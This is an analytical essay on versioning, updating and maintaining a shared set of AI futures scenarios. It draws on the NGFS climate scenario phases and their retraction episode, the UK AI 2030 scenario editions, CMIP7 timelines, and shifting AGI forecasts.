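Suppose an older study found a 5 percent fall in wages with version 1.0, and other researchers now find a 9 percent fall with version 2.0. Judging by the three models, two or three points of the four-point gap probably come from the new version, and the other one or two from the difference in methods. If the models' results had shifted by 0, 3 and 12 points instead, no simple adjustment would work, and the maintainer would have to warn readers not to compare results across the two versions.

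### Five releases for central banks

The closest working model is the set of climate scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors. Banks use the scenarios to estimate what they could lose from climate change and from the policies meant to limit it. In a note to users, NGFS (2024) argued that a common framework makes results comparable across institutions and countries and saves each institution the cost of building its own.

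NGFS calls its main releases "phases". The first came out in 2020 and the second in 2021. In September 2022, Phase III updated the data but kept the 2021 narratives. NGFS (2022) told users that Phase III superseded both earlier releases.

Phase IV followed in November 2023 and added droughts and heatwaves to the floods and cyclones already covered. It also assumed less carbon capture, after users questioned the technology's potential, and left out machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air.

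Phase V of the NGFS climate scenarios, released in November 2024, introduced a new damage function, the formula that turns changes in the climate into lost economic output. It also moved to version 3.0 of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, according to NGFS's *General questions*. A shared set of AI scenarios would similarly depend on outside work if it used someone else's measure of AI's abilities, and its list of changes would also need to include the version of that measure.

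Phase V shows a weakness in the illustrative scheme. Its two main changes were to data and methods, so a rule that reserves whole numbers for new narratives or drivers would make it a minor release. Yet NGFS (2024) reported that estimated losses from gradual climate change had risen significantly because of the new function. In Phase IV, the loss under current policies was already as much as 14 percent of GDP by 2050. A bank that moved to Phase V could see its estimated losses jump even though its loans and the storyline had not changed. A better rule would give a release a new whole number whenever its results are not comparable with those of the previous release, whatever the cause.

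Central banks have used different phases of the NGFS scenarios in their stress tests. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, a consultancy's review, lists the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada as users of Phase II. Singapore's central bank used Phase III, while those of Hong Kong and Japan used Phase IV. Anyone who compares the London and Hong Kong tests is therefore also comparing two versions. Many authorities adjust the scenarios too. In a survey covering 36 jurisdictions, more than half of the authorities that had used the NGFS scenarios had changed them, so knowing the phase isn't enough to know everything a test assumed.

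### Corrections and citations

Within each phase, the academic institutes that build the scenarios also issue smaller, numbered releases of the data. They published version 3.1 on 7 September 2022 and had reached version 3.4 by 14 October. They issued version 3.4 because a processing error had kept some of the promised updates out of version 3.3. *NGFS Climate Scenarios Data Set* (Richters, Bertram and colleagues, 2022) explains the error and lists the changes.

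Most items on their list are routine repairs, such as removing a label that described oil prices in dollars as an index. But one item changed the meaning of the variable "Transition effects", which had covered only the effect of a carbon price and now also included the effect of recycling the revenue into the economy. An economist who downloaded this variable in September and again in late October would have had two different quantities under the same name. Numbering such a change as a correction is risky because users may not read the list.

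Other corrections show why a scenario set needs updating after its first release. In the version 4.2 notes to *NGFS Climate Scenarios Data Set*, Richters, Kriegler and colleagues reported a unit error in one model's figures for passenger and freight transport. Fixing it made the values 1,000 times smaller. The same release corrected an error that users could more easily have missed, in which one model's energy emissions didn't add up properly with those from industry.

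The institutes have been less consistent about citation. They describe the data in Zenodo, an online research archive, but keep the files on a separate site. The Zenodo entry for version 3.1 is still available, with a notice that a newer version exists. The entries for version 4.2 and Phase V give the same download address, so someone who wants the older data has to check which release the site is providing.

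Even a permanent identifier can be ambiguous. The catalogue of IIASA, one of the institutes, lists both *NGFS Climate Scenarios Data Set* (Bertram, van Ruijven and colleagues, 2021) and *NGFS Climate Scenarios Data Set V.5* (Richters, Kriegler and colleagues, 2024) under the same identifier. A study that cites only this identifier could be using either release. Some versions in between have their own identifiers, as every version in a shared AI set should.

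### When a released input proves faulty

The damage function in Phase V came from a paper that Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published in *Nature* in 2024. It covered more aspects of the climate than average temperature, including the variability of temperature and rainfall, and it let the economic harm from a climate shock persist. According to Retraction Watch (2025), *Nature* corrected the paper in July 2024, four months before NGFS released Phase V, because some figures appeared as decimals instead of percentage points.

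In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques. One found that the results were sensitive to removing a single country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. The other argued that the paper might understate its uncertainty, because it hadn't allowed for the fact that neighbouring regions tend to have similar outcomes.

NGFS then posted a notice about the critiques on the page where it had released Phase V (NGFS, 2024). The notice added that the paper's analysis had been revised, with limited effects on the results, and that the revision still had to pass peer review. In November, NGFS's *Guide to climate scenario analysis for central banks and supervisors* (2025) listed the affected outputs.

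*Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. Its authors agreed with the decision and planned to submit a new version. Fox News reported that the projected drop in global income had gone from 19 to 17 percent after revision, but according to the retraction note, the changes were "too substantial for a correction". A small change in the headline figure can therefore hide a serious problem with the method or the uncertainty, and a maintainer who looked only at that figure might treat the change as a minor fix.

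On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) asked users to bear it in mind, restated which results were unaffected and promised a new method in the next release, due at the end of 2026. It also announced an independent scientific advisory committee for future releases. It did not withdraw Phase V or issue a corrected version.

In *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, Roger Pielke (2025) called this response inadequate and argued that users should ignore the Phase V results altogether. That goes too far, because many of the results don't depend on the retracted paper. A bank that had studied only the cost of climate policy could keep its work, except for anything based on one model's "integrated" run, in which climate damage also affects the economy and emissions.

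Pielke's criticism is stronger for the affected results. A bank that is told to be aware of the retraction still doesn't know which damage estimate to use. NGFS had no good replacement ready, because the revised paper hadn't passed peer review. But it could have marked the affected figures as withdrawn and recommended the Phase IV estimates in the meantime, or reissued Phase V with the older damage function. The older function gave lower losses and covered fewer effects of climate change, so NGFS would have had to explain that these estimates were probably incomplete.

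The warnings also didn't appear everywhere users might look. In April 2026, four months after the retraction, the Phase V page still carried the August notice, which mentions critiques but not the retraction. NGFS updates its long-term scenarios every two years, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *NGFS VI*, and the replacement for Phase V had not yet appeared among NGFS's latest publications by late October 2026.

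The illustrative scheme needs a rule for such cases, because withdrawing a version is different from retiring it. A retired version is out of date, but old studies that used it are still sound on their own terms. Nobody should have relied on a withdrawn figure, including in studies already published. The warning should therefore appear in the data file and on the version's page, with a list of affected variables and advice on what to use instead. The faulty file should stay in the archive, clearly marked, so that people can check which published results it affected.

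An AI set could have the same problem if one influential measurement determined all its capability trajectories. METR, a research group, estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and its figures are among the evidence for the UK scenarios. The Government Office for Science stresses that it drew on many sources rather than extrapolating from one benchmark. Using many sources protects the scenarios against an error in METR's data, but it makes errors harder to trace because nobody can recalculate a trajectory that rests partly on expert judgement.

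### What changed between the UK editions

The first edition of the UK scenarios shows how a missing version number can cause confusion. The Government Office for Science developed the scenarios in 2023, in time for the AI Safety Summit that November. The report has January 2024 on its cover, but the government didn't publish it until April 2025. The second edition, from June 2026, refers to the first as the "Jan. 2024", "April 2024" and "April 2025" report in different places. The "April 2024" date appears to be a mistake.

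Most of the work on the first edition was done before the end of 2023, and AI changed a lot between then and its publication in early 2025. A reader who goes by the publication date would assume that it reflects what experts knew in early 2025. A shared set should therefore give both its release date and the date of its latest evidence.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) warned that parts of it might soon be out of date. The second edition has an annex that matches the old scenarios to the new ones and explains the main changes. This annex is the closest thing in AI scenario work to the list of changes in the illustrative scheme.

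| First edition | Second edition | Changes in scores, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access from 1 to 2; adoption from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1; global cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Safety was already 1 |
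| None | Augmented Growth | New scenario |

Besides separating labour displacement from adoption, the office moved constraints on computing power and data into the capability driver and renamed several other drivers, changing "safety" to "security", for example. It had deliberately left any largely favourable scenario out of the first edition, but it added one, Augmented Growth, to the second to balance risks and opportunities. Under the illustrative scheme, these changes would clearly make the second edition version 2.0.

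The scores in the annex are less comparable across editions than they look, because the office redefined the ends of each scale for the second edition. Capability scores 3 in AI "Wild West", meaning continued progress, and 1 in the newer Open Frontier, meaning a slowdown. These scores measure change from different starting points, so AI isn't necessarily less capable in Open Frontier. To compare capability across the editions, a researcher would need a description of the same abilities in both, such as the longest project that AI can finish alone.

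The annex also wrongly lists the new access score for Slow Burn as 2, while the scenario itself has a 3. A release numbered 2.1 could fix the error.

The merger created a larger gap. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, developers release highly capable open models, and both misuse and accidents cause harm. In Take-Off, which absorbed this scenario, the United States controls access to the leading systems. Open Frontier has open models, but they are much less capable. A researcher who had used the first edition to study very powerful open models would find no equivalent scenario in the second, so rerunning the study could not link the results. The maintainer of a shared set could keep a dropped scenario as an optional extra until the studies that depend on it finish.

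The annex is most useful for the reasons it gives, which mostly concern the design of the scenarios rather than news about AI. For example, the office raised the adoption score in Transformation Economy because many firms would have to use AI before it could displace workers on the scale the scenario describes, which was equally true in 2023. Without the explanation, a reader might think firms were adopting AI faster than expected.

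### Recording every change

The same ambiguity prompted *We need Git for AI Timelines* (2026), a forum post about forecasts rather than scenarios. Git is software that programmers use to record each change to a file, with its author, date and reason. The post proposes a public collection of forecasts kept in the same way. Each forecaster would have one file, giving probabilities for a range of dates when an agreed event might happen, and would explain each revision in a short message. Readers could see what had changed, and others could copy a file and develop their own variant.

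The main example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group, the AI Futures Project, publishes quarterly updates. In early 2026 he moved his estimate of when AI could automate coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to his group's post, about half of the 18-month shift came from lowering the amount of autonomous work such a system must be able to do, from three years' worth to one. The stated reason was that a new Claude model had impressed him. A reader who saw only the two dates might think AI had advanced 18 months faster than he expected, when much of the difference came from the lower threshold.

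A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group could make small updates to its own website at any time, but worried about the effort. A set of scenarios would take more work to update, because changing one driver can affect several narratives and all the figures based on them.

Frequent updates also suit forecasts better than scenarios. A forecaster should change a probability as soon as the evidence changes, while an economist halfway through a study needs the inputs to stay the same. Programmers handle this by changing a working draft as often as every day and publishing a fixed, numbered copy from time to time. The maintainers of a shared set of AI scenarios could do the same and keep a public record of each proposed change. Researchers would cite only the numbered copies.

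This would also give people time to argue about new evidence. Five days after Kokotajlo's update, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Commenters on the post disagreed about whether the jump was a one-off gain from making the model larger or a sign that companies could keep gaining from larger models. The maintainer could try out either view in a working draft and reverse it later without affecting anyone's published results.

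## Whether a climate-style process would be too slow for AI

Climate researchers can live with scenarios that are several years old, because they study a whole century. Many AI scenarios stop around 2030, and the technology they describe changes within months. A shared set could be out of date before anyone had finished using it. Nobody appears to have made this objection in full, although Carlsen and colleagues come close when they warn that AI could make the climate scenarios themselves obsolete. As an argument, it has four premises:

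1. Climate scenarios take many years to write and to come into use.
2. AI changes within months.
3. Outdated scenarios mislead the people who use them.
4. A faster process would lose the review and participation that make people trust a common set.

If all four are true, a shared AI set would be either stale or untrusted.

### How long climate scenarios take

*Scenarios* gives dates for the climate scenarios up to the SSPs. The last row of the table covers the new scenarios for CMIP7, the seventh round of the international comparison of climate models.

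| Scenarios | Years of work | How researchers produced them |
|---|---|---|
| SA90 | 1988–1990 | An IPCC expert group wrote four scenarios |
| IS92 | 1991–1994 | An update with six scenarios, all from one model |
| SRES | 1996–2000 | 50 authors produced 40 scenarios with six models |
| RCPs | 2005–2010 | Researchers chose four pathways from published studies |
| SSPs | 2010–2016 | An open process led to five narratives with data |
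| CMIP7 scenarios | 2023–2026 | An open process led to seven emissions scenarios |

The RCPs and SSPs together took eleven years, far longer than the early sets, which a few people wrote for a narrower purpose.

The current round of climate scenarios took just over three years to go from a first meeting to public emissions data. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that the project first met in June 2023. It presented its ideas in two webinars that September, sent a draft to an advisory group of about 80 people late in the year, and held an open review in May 2024. Emissions modelling began in September 2024 and was nearly complete when their paper came out in April 2026. The first climate model runs were due to start that spring and take about three months. The project released the emissions data to the public on 1 September 2026 (Hausfather 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*).

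Design and consultation therefore took 15 months, and modelling emissions took about a year and a half. An AI set would need the design and consultation but not the climate models, which accounted for much of the delay in the previous round, when about five years passed between the first emissions data and the last climate runs. Whether it would need a long modelling stage depends on which numbers it includes. A maintainer could publish inputs, such as the share of tasks AI can do, without waiting for modelling. Modelled outputs, such as unemployment, would take longer because several teams would have to run each scenario.

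Climate researchers have also saved time by working in parallel. They took the RCPs from existing studies so that climate modellers could start before the SSPs were ready, and accepted that the four pathways rested on inconsistent assumptions about society. The maintainer of an AI set could similarly publish capability trajectories first and descriptions of society later.

The first premise is therefore true of climate research, but it is weak evidence of how long a set of AI scenarios would take. CFG produced its AI scenarios in eight months, from August 2024 to April 2025.

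### How fast AI and opinions about it change

Sarma and colleagues report that the median date AI researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer between surveys in 2022 and 2023, from 2060 to 2047. The date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer. These opinions are not very firm, however, since rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

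Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI begins to transform society in the late 2020s, "annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions". They give the example of the International AI Safety Report, whose first edition came out in January 2025 and needed two updates, in October and November, before the second edition in February 2026.

Sarma and colleagues' report also aged quickly. A table in it from early 2026 puts the leading models well below experts on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. Later that year, GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 38 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 98 percent on a revised version of Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A scenario that placed expert-level FrontierMath results in 2028 would have been out of date within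 the year.

Yet a nearly perfect score on one test doesn't show how much room for progress remains. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. The models had a budget of $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

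Forecasts can also change direction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists past estimates by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with others. The table shows the year by which each of them gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

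| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft of *AI 2027* | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's estimate had moved by a year before the story was published. In the nine months after publication, both men moved their estimates later. In April 2026, both moved them about a year and a half earlier, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, the group moved its estimates slightly earlier again.

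After the April update, Kokotajlo's estimate was around mid-2029, only about a year later than it was when *AI 2027* came out. A maintainer who had followed every change would have slowed the scenarios down several times and then sped them up again, while one who had waited a year would have made a single, smaller change. AI does change within months, but some changes in forecasts cancel out, and updating the scenarios for every one would give researchers extra work for little benefit.

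### Which parts go out of date

The SSP narratives used in climate scenarios date from the last decade and still underlie the CMIP7 scenarios, but their data needed an update in 2024. Hausfather reports that SSP2, the middle pathway, now has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than before, and that income per person in most pathways is 10 to 25 percent lower than before.

The emissions at the two ends of the range needed more revision. The lowest of the old scenarios, SSP1-1.9, had emissions falling rapidly from 2020, which didn't happen. It allowed about 110 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, while its replacement allows about 310 billion. The highest, SSP5-8.5, reached 126 billion tonnes a year in 2100, compared with 55 billion in the new High scenario. The new Medium scenario has roughly the same emissions as the old SSP2-4.5.

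Faster revision would have solved only part of the problem with SSP5-8.5, the highest-emissions scenario. That scenario ends the century about 1.7 °C warmer than the path implied by today's policies. Hausfather attributes around 0.7 °C of this gap to progress in cutting emissions. The rest arose because the scenario was a worst case that was never particularly likely, so a newer version would still have misled anyone who took it for a forecast.

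The lowest scenario in a range fails when real systems overtake it, as they had already overtaken the OECD's stall scenario when it was published. The highest fails when its date passes without the predicted systems. A set of three scenarios, with AGI arriving in 2027, arriving in 2032 and not arriving before 2040, would have covered every estimate in the table above. A single scenario built around 2027 would have looked doubtful within months.

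A wide range is less useful if the set covers only a few years. Sarma and colleagues think the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 matters little in practice to decision-makers, who should prepare for both. But in a scenario that ends in 2030, an economist can study three years of AGI's effects if it arrives in 2027 and none if it arrives in 2030. Extending the scenarios to 2040 would make the exact year matter less.

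*AI 2027* can also be tested, because it contains so many dated predictions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, compared it with events 16 months after publication and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the story. The story put China's best models about six months behind those of the leading American company, and the real gap was about seven months. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened. The largest error was in the prediction of public attention to AI, though the group now doubts that it chose a good measure.

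They judged their own work, and one story is limited evidence. Still, the story's account of how AI would develop has held up better than its predictions about politics. Anyone still using the story could also correct its pace. At 75 percent of the predicted speed, a development that takes 12 months in the story would take 16 in reality.

The maintainer of a shared set could make this correction easier by dating events from a capability level instead of a calendar year. A scenario could have firms automate most customer service within two years of AI being able to do it reliably. If the capability arrived late, the rest of the scenario would shift with it. This wouldn't work for events such as elections and the construction of power stations, which follow schedules that don't depend on AI capabilities. Users would also have to choose a start date, and two teams that chose different dates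 would no longer be using the same scenario.

### How old the evidence would be

A little arithmetic shows how much the speed of the process matters. Let D be the time it takes to develop a version and R the time between one version and the next. If the authors gather their evidence at the start, it is already D old on the day of release. It is D + R old when the next version replaces it. If people use the set evenly over that period, the average age of the evidence is

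average age = D + R/2

If a set of scenarios takes five years to develop, as the RCPs did, and a new version comes out every six years, the current version is on average 5 + 3 = 8 years old, counting from the start of its development. With CFG's eight months of development and a new version every year, the average age is 8 + 6 = 14 months.

| Process | Development (D) | Interval (R) | Average age | Age when replaced |
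|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-style | 5 years | 6 years | 8 years | 11 years |
| Yearly | 8 months | 12 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| Twice a year | 8 months | 6 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| Yearly, with faster development | 4 months | 12 months | 10 months | 16 months |

Cutting development time by a month lowers the average by a month, twice as much as cutting the interval between releases by a month. Halving development time therefore helps slightly more than publishing twice as often, and it leaves researchers with fewer versions to deal with. With eight months of development and a release every six months, the maintainer would also have to start each version before finishing the last.

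The formula overstates the age of the evidence if the writers keep adding to it as they work. CFG revised its scenarios throughout the eight months, so some of its evidence was quite recent at the end. The CMIP7 scenarios use observed emissions up to 2023, and the modellers stayed close to current trends for the next two years. But a fact added late can contradict parts of the set that reviewers have already approved.

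Fourteen months is still a long time in AI. The length of software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to Sarma and colleagues. At that rate it would grow fourfold in 14 months, and at Kokotajlo's more recent estimate of four months per doubling, about elevenfold. The evidence would also be old relative to the period covered. Fourteen months is almost a quarter of a five-year AI scenario, while eight years is about a tenth of a climate scenario that runs from 2015 to 2100.

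Researchers would add a delay of their own. If an economist takes a year to complete a study, the scenario's evidence will on average be 26 months old when the results appear. If she writes her own scenario from current evidence, that evidence will be 12 months old. Using the common set therefore means relying on evidence that is 14 months older, but it lets her compare her results with other people's. That may not be worthwhile for a study of next year's coding tools. It looks better for a study of how unemployment insurance would cope with mass automation, because the answer depends less on what the newest model can do.

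### What review adds

The last premise is that people trust climate scenarios because so many others had time to comment on them. The evidence for this is mixed. In the current round, the organisers enlarged the steering committee and created the advisory group to get a wider range of views. Both early reviews drew many comments.

But a long process can also narrow participation. *Scenarios* describes how, after 2005, modellers met almost every other month for several years. The meetings created a small, close-knit community, but outsiders complained that they couldn't see how the models worked. People with teaching duties or no travel budget would have struggled to keep up with that schedule. They might find it easier to join a shorter process with an announced comment period.

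An eight-month process could include two public comment periods of six weeks each and still leave five months for writing and revision. It would leave less time to resolve a serious disagreement. If experts from poorer countries objected that every scenario left out their labour markets, the authors might have time to add a paragraph but not to redesign the set. They could deal with the objection in the next version, as long as they recorded it and the next version was only a year away. The fourth premise is therefore too strong, though a short schedule does limit how much reviewers can change.

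### Four ways to keep a set current

The simplest remedy is to release a new version on the same date every year. Researchers could plan around it, and nobody would have to decide whether events justified a revision. However, studies would be spread over more versions. Suppose that researchers complete 60 studies in six years. If they all use one version, 1,770 pairs of studies share the same scenarios. If ten studies use each of six yearly versions, only 270 pairs do. The maintainer could make some of the other pairs comparable by running the same models on successive versions, but would have to do so every year.

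A schedule is also easy to miss. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned to update their forecasts every quarter. The second-quarter update came out in mid-August because other publications had taken priority, and by early October their organisation, the AI Futures Project, had posted no further update on its website. A set of scenarios with outside reviewers would probably be harder to keep on schedule than three people's forecasts.

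Alternatively, the maintainer could revise the set only when a specified event occurs. Sarma and colleagues recommend such triggers for government plans. They suggest reconsidering the assumptions behind slower scenarios when AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The maintainer would then not need to publish a new version in a quiet year, and could respond to a sudden advance without waiting for a scheduled update.

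However, they warn against "trip wires" that lead automatically to a response. AI has passed professional examinations and one supposedly difficult benchmark after another, and governments didn't change course dramatically at any of these points. People find it hard to choose thresholds in advance and tend to argue about their importance once AI has crossed them. A trigger based on FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, would have gone off in September 2026, but a score on a mathematics test is weak evidence about wages or trade. For scenarios, a safer trigger would start a review, after which the maintainer could decide to change nothing and publish the reasons.

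The most useful trigger for a revision might be a failure of the set, such as real systems passing the 2030 level of its slowest scenario. Someone would have to measure this reliably, but AI companies hold most of the data on how far they have automated their own research, and they sometimes have a stake in the public tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that OpenAI had not seen, so there is no sign that access raised its score. Still, a maintainer would want evidence from several independent sources before revising a set that many researchers were using. Event-based revision also makes planning harder, since a new version could appear in the middle of a study.

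The maintainer could also revise the data often and the narratives rarely. Climate researchers did this when they updated the SSP data in 2024, and the central banks' network once did the same between full revisions. For an AI set, narratives that took eight months to write and stayed in place for three years would rest on evidence averaging 26 months old, compared with five months for data that took two months to prepare and changed every six months.

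Under this arrangement, a scenario's narrative can stop matching its data. The narrative might describe AI as an assistant that needs frequent guidance, while the latest data show it finishing month-long projects alone. Economists would then use the data and political scientists the narrative, so they would study different futures under the same name. The maintainer could reduce this risk by writing narratives about relationships, such as adoption lagging far behind capability, and leaving levels and dates to the data. It would still need to rewrite a narrative when the data no longer fitted it.

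The fourth remedy is to let AI do some of the work. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used a language model to write scenarios for Germany's energy transition. They report that the method can produce a new set of consistent scenarios "in days instead of months".

One model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. The simulated experts were instructed to argue and not to agree too quickly. They settled on 15 drivers with three possible states each, which gives more than 14 million combinations. They then scored, from −3 to +3, how strongly each state of one driver hinders or supports each state of another.

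The scores can be used to test whether a scenario is consistent. In an invented AI example, suppose high capability gives +2 to fast adoption and 0 to slow adoption, while strict regulation gives −3 to fast adoption and +1 to slow. The totals are −1 for fast adoption and +1 for slow. A scenario with high capability, strict regulation and fast adoption fails the test because slow adoption has the higher total.

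Ross and Ross ran 10,000 simulations with random changes to the scores, to see which futures would still appear if the experts' judgements were slightly wrong. Next, the model role-played ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and environmental groups, who chose one pathway from four candidates. Finally, it role-played three modelling experts who turned that pathway into numbers. The model's discussions run to more than 250,000 words, and anyone can look up the reason for a particular score.

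Ross and Ross acknowledge that a scenario can pass the consistency test and still make a poor story, and they recommend that people check it at selected stages. They offer the German case as a proof of concept, not as evidence that simulated experts judge as well as real ones. Five characters played by one model may share its blind spots even if they argue with each other. If a model stands in for a trade unionist, the real union isn't consulted and can't raise objections during the process. AI scenarios raise a further difficulty because the model would come from a company whose future they describe.

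Language models wrote most of Sarma and colleagues' report between October and December 2025, under the direction of a small team. Checking the text still took time. The team found wrong citations, misattributed quotations and outdated facts, and corrected them over dozens of exchanges. It also had to add new developments during peer review, because AI companies kept releasing models.

AI may therefore be most useful for the parts of the work that don't need anyone's consent, such as testing thousands of combinations or finding every passage that a changed figure affects. Suppose an eight-month process consists of four months of drafting and four of review. If AI cut drafting to one month and review still took four, the average age of the evidence under a yearly release would fall from 14 months to 11. Publishing every six months instead would achieve the same reduction, but researchers would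 have to cope with twice as many versions.

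## Who would maintain the set

Whoever maintains the set would have to bring experts together, correct mistakes, answer users' questions and still be operating when the next version is due. Nobody appears to have proposed an organisation to do this for a shared set of AI scenarios. Two proposals come fairly close, one for a group that would prepare for AI crises and one for an AI conference to seek scientific consensus on policy. Other bodies are candidates only because they already do similar work.

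### Seven tasks

A maintainer's job consists of seven tasks, which different organisations could share:

- convening, which means choosing the experts and running the meetings
- drafting the narratives and data
- approving each version and settling disputes
- hosting the data and the archive of old versions
- answering users' questions and collecting reports of errors
- revising the set
- paying for all of this

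Drafting, approving and hosting the scenarios require different strengths. A small team that works well together can draft them quickly, but people whom users trust have to approve them. A university library could host the data without employing anyone who knows about AI.

Climate researchers divide the work among several groups. The International Committee on New Integrated Climate Change Assessment Scenarios (ICONICS) coordinates work on the SSPs. Its 20-member steering committee includes people who model emissions, study the effects of climate change or work on biodiversity. Several members, including Keywan Riahi, Brian O'Neill and Detlef van Vuuren, helped create the SSPs.

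ICONICS is now coordinating a 2026–2030 review of the SSPs. The Scenario Evolution Process Working Group, which leads the review, has left open whether they need a minor update or a complete redesign. It is surveying users and has invited papers for a journal special issue. Although the SSPs are widely used, maintaining them depends largely on unpaid work. Volunteers launched the review process, and the group is looking for money to pay coordinators, hold regional workshops and cover travel for researchers from poorer countries.

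The Scenario Compass database is separate, and modelling teams keep the rights to the data they submit. According to IAMC, a scenario must come from a formal quantitative model and run to at least 2040, so most existing AI scenarios would not qualify. IPCC authors can draw on the database for the next report, but they choose which scenarios to use, so the people who store the data don't control which scenarios become prominent.

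The central banks' climate scenarios follow another pattern. The banks' network publishes the set, while academic institutes build it and look after the data. When organisations split the work like this, one named body needs the power to withdraw a faulty figure everywhere it appears. Otherwise, each organisation may assume that another has warned the users.

### Six tests, and where they conflict

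A good maintainer would pass six tests:

- Independence: AI companies can't reward or punish it for what it publishes.
- Technical knowledge: its staff can tell whether a new result is a real advance.
- Access to evidence: it can see relevant data that companies haven't published.
- Acceptance: researchers and governments in many countries are willing to use its work.
- Speed: it can publish a new version within about a year.
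- Lasting funds: it can expect to exist in five years.

A maintainer would find it hard to be independent and still have access to the best evidence. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But AI companies hold the best data on how far AI is speeding up AI research, such as internal measures of productivity and records of code changes. A maintainer without this data would have to guess at one of the main differences between slow and fast scenarios, yet getting it would mean depending on companies that have a stake in the result.

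That stake doesn't always favor the same kind of scenario. A company that wants investors may like a scenario with very fast progress. When legislators are debating AI's effect on employment, the same company may prefer one in which few people lose their jobs. So readers can't correct for a company's influence by assuming that its figures are always too high.

Undisclosed influence can damage trust even if the figures are sound. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems to FrontierMath didn't learn that OpenAI had paid for it until the day the company announced its o3 model's results. The disclosure raised doubts about the benchmark.

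Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies could share sensitive data with regulators or independent evaluators through a trusted consortium. The Scenario Compass already lets climate teams submit unpublished scenarios. IPCC authors may see these, but the data otherwise stay private until a journal accepts the accompanying paper. The drafters of an AI set could see company data on similar terms.

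However, the companies' data might stay private, whereas the climate data usually become public eventually. The maintainer might have to publish a range that readers can't check, such as "AI does 30 to 50 percent of the research work at leading companies" (an invented figure). It could at least state how many companies supplied data and who examined the data. Companies may also refuse to take part, since competitors or regulators could use what they reveal. Sarma and colleagues think getting companies to share may take an industry agreement or government help.

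Acceptance also conflicts with speed. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments trust an assessment more if they have had a say in it, but that too much involvement damages its scientific credibility. The IPCC and IPBES handle this with elaborate procedures in which governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve summaries. An assessment cycle takes six or seven years at the IPCC and three at IPBES.

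*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* explains that governments edit the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, though scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the evidence. If AI scenarios were edited this way, American and Chinese officials might have to agree on a sentence about which country starts an arms race, and they could easily spend a year on it or remove the scenario.

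### A research network or a small team

The AI Scenarios Network brought together many of the people who could write a shared set. Convergence Analysis founded the network in July 2024 to raise awareness of AI scenario research and argue for its importance in governing AI. Its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* says the network had more than 30 members from different organisations. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* adds that the members met regularly. Neither account mentions any scenarios the members wrote together.

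In March 2025, Convergence Analysis planned to keep the network going, but its money was due to run out in June. It had raised $200,000 in new donations that year, against a budget of $875,000, and needed another $440,000 to last until December. The network appears to have left no public trace of activity since then. An informal group can meet without announcing it, but researchers couldn't rely on one to correct data or publish a new version on time.

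The same accounts give a rough idea of what a maintainer would cost. Convergence Analysis expected to spend $825,000 on salaries and related costs for nine people in 2025, or about $92,000 each. It spent $77,000 in 2024 on a conference in Boston for 25 experts. At those rates, four staff and two meetings a year would cost about $520,000, not including payments to modelling teams.

A permanent team would be more reliable than a network. Marie Davidsen Buhl of the research organisation Rethink Priorities proposed a scenario analysis group in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The group would study events that could happen within about five years, such as a war between the US and China or strong evidence that human-level AI is a year away. It would advise organisations concerned with existential risk on how to prepare, and run simulation exercises with them. Buhl didn't propose that other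 researchers use the scenarios as common inputs.

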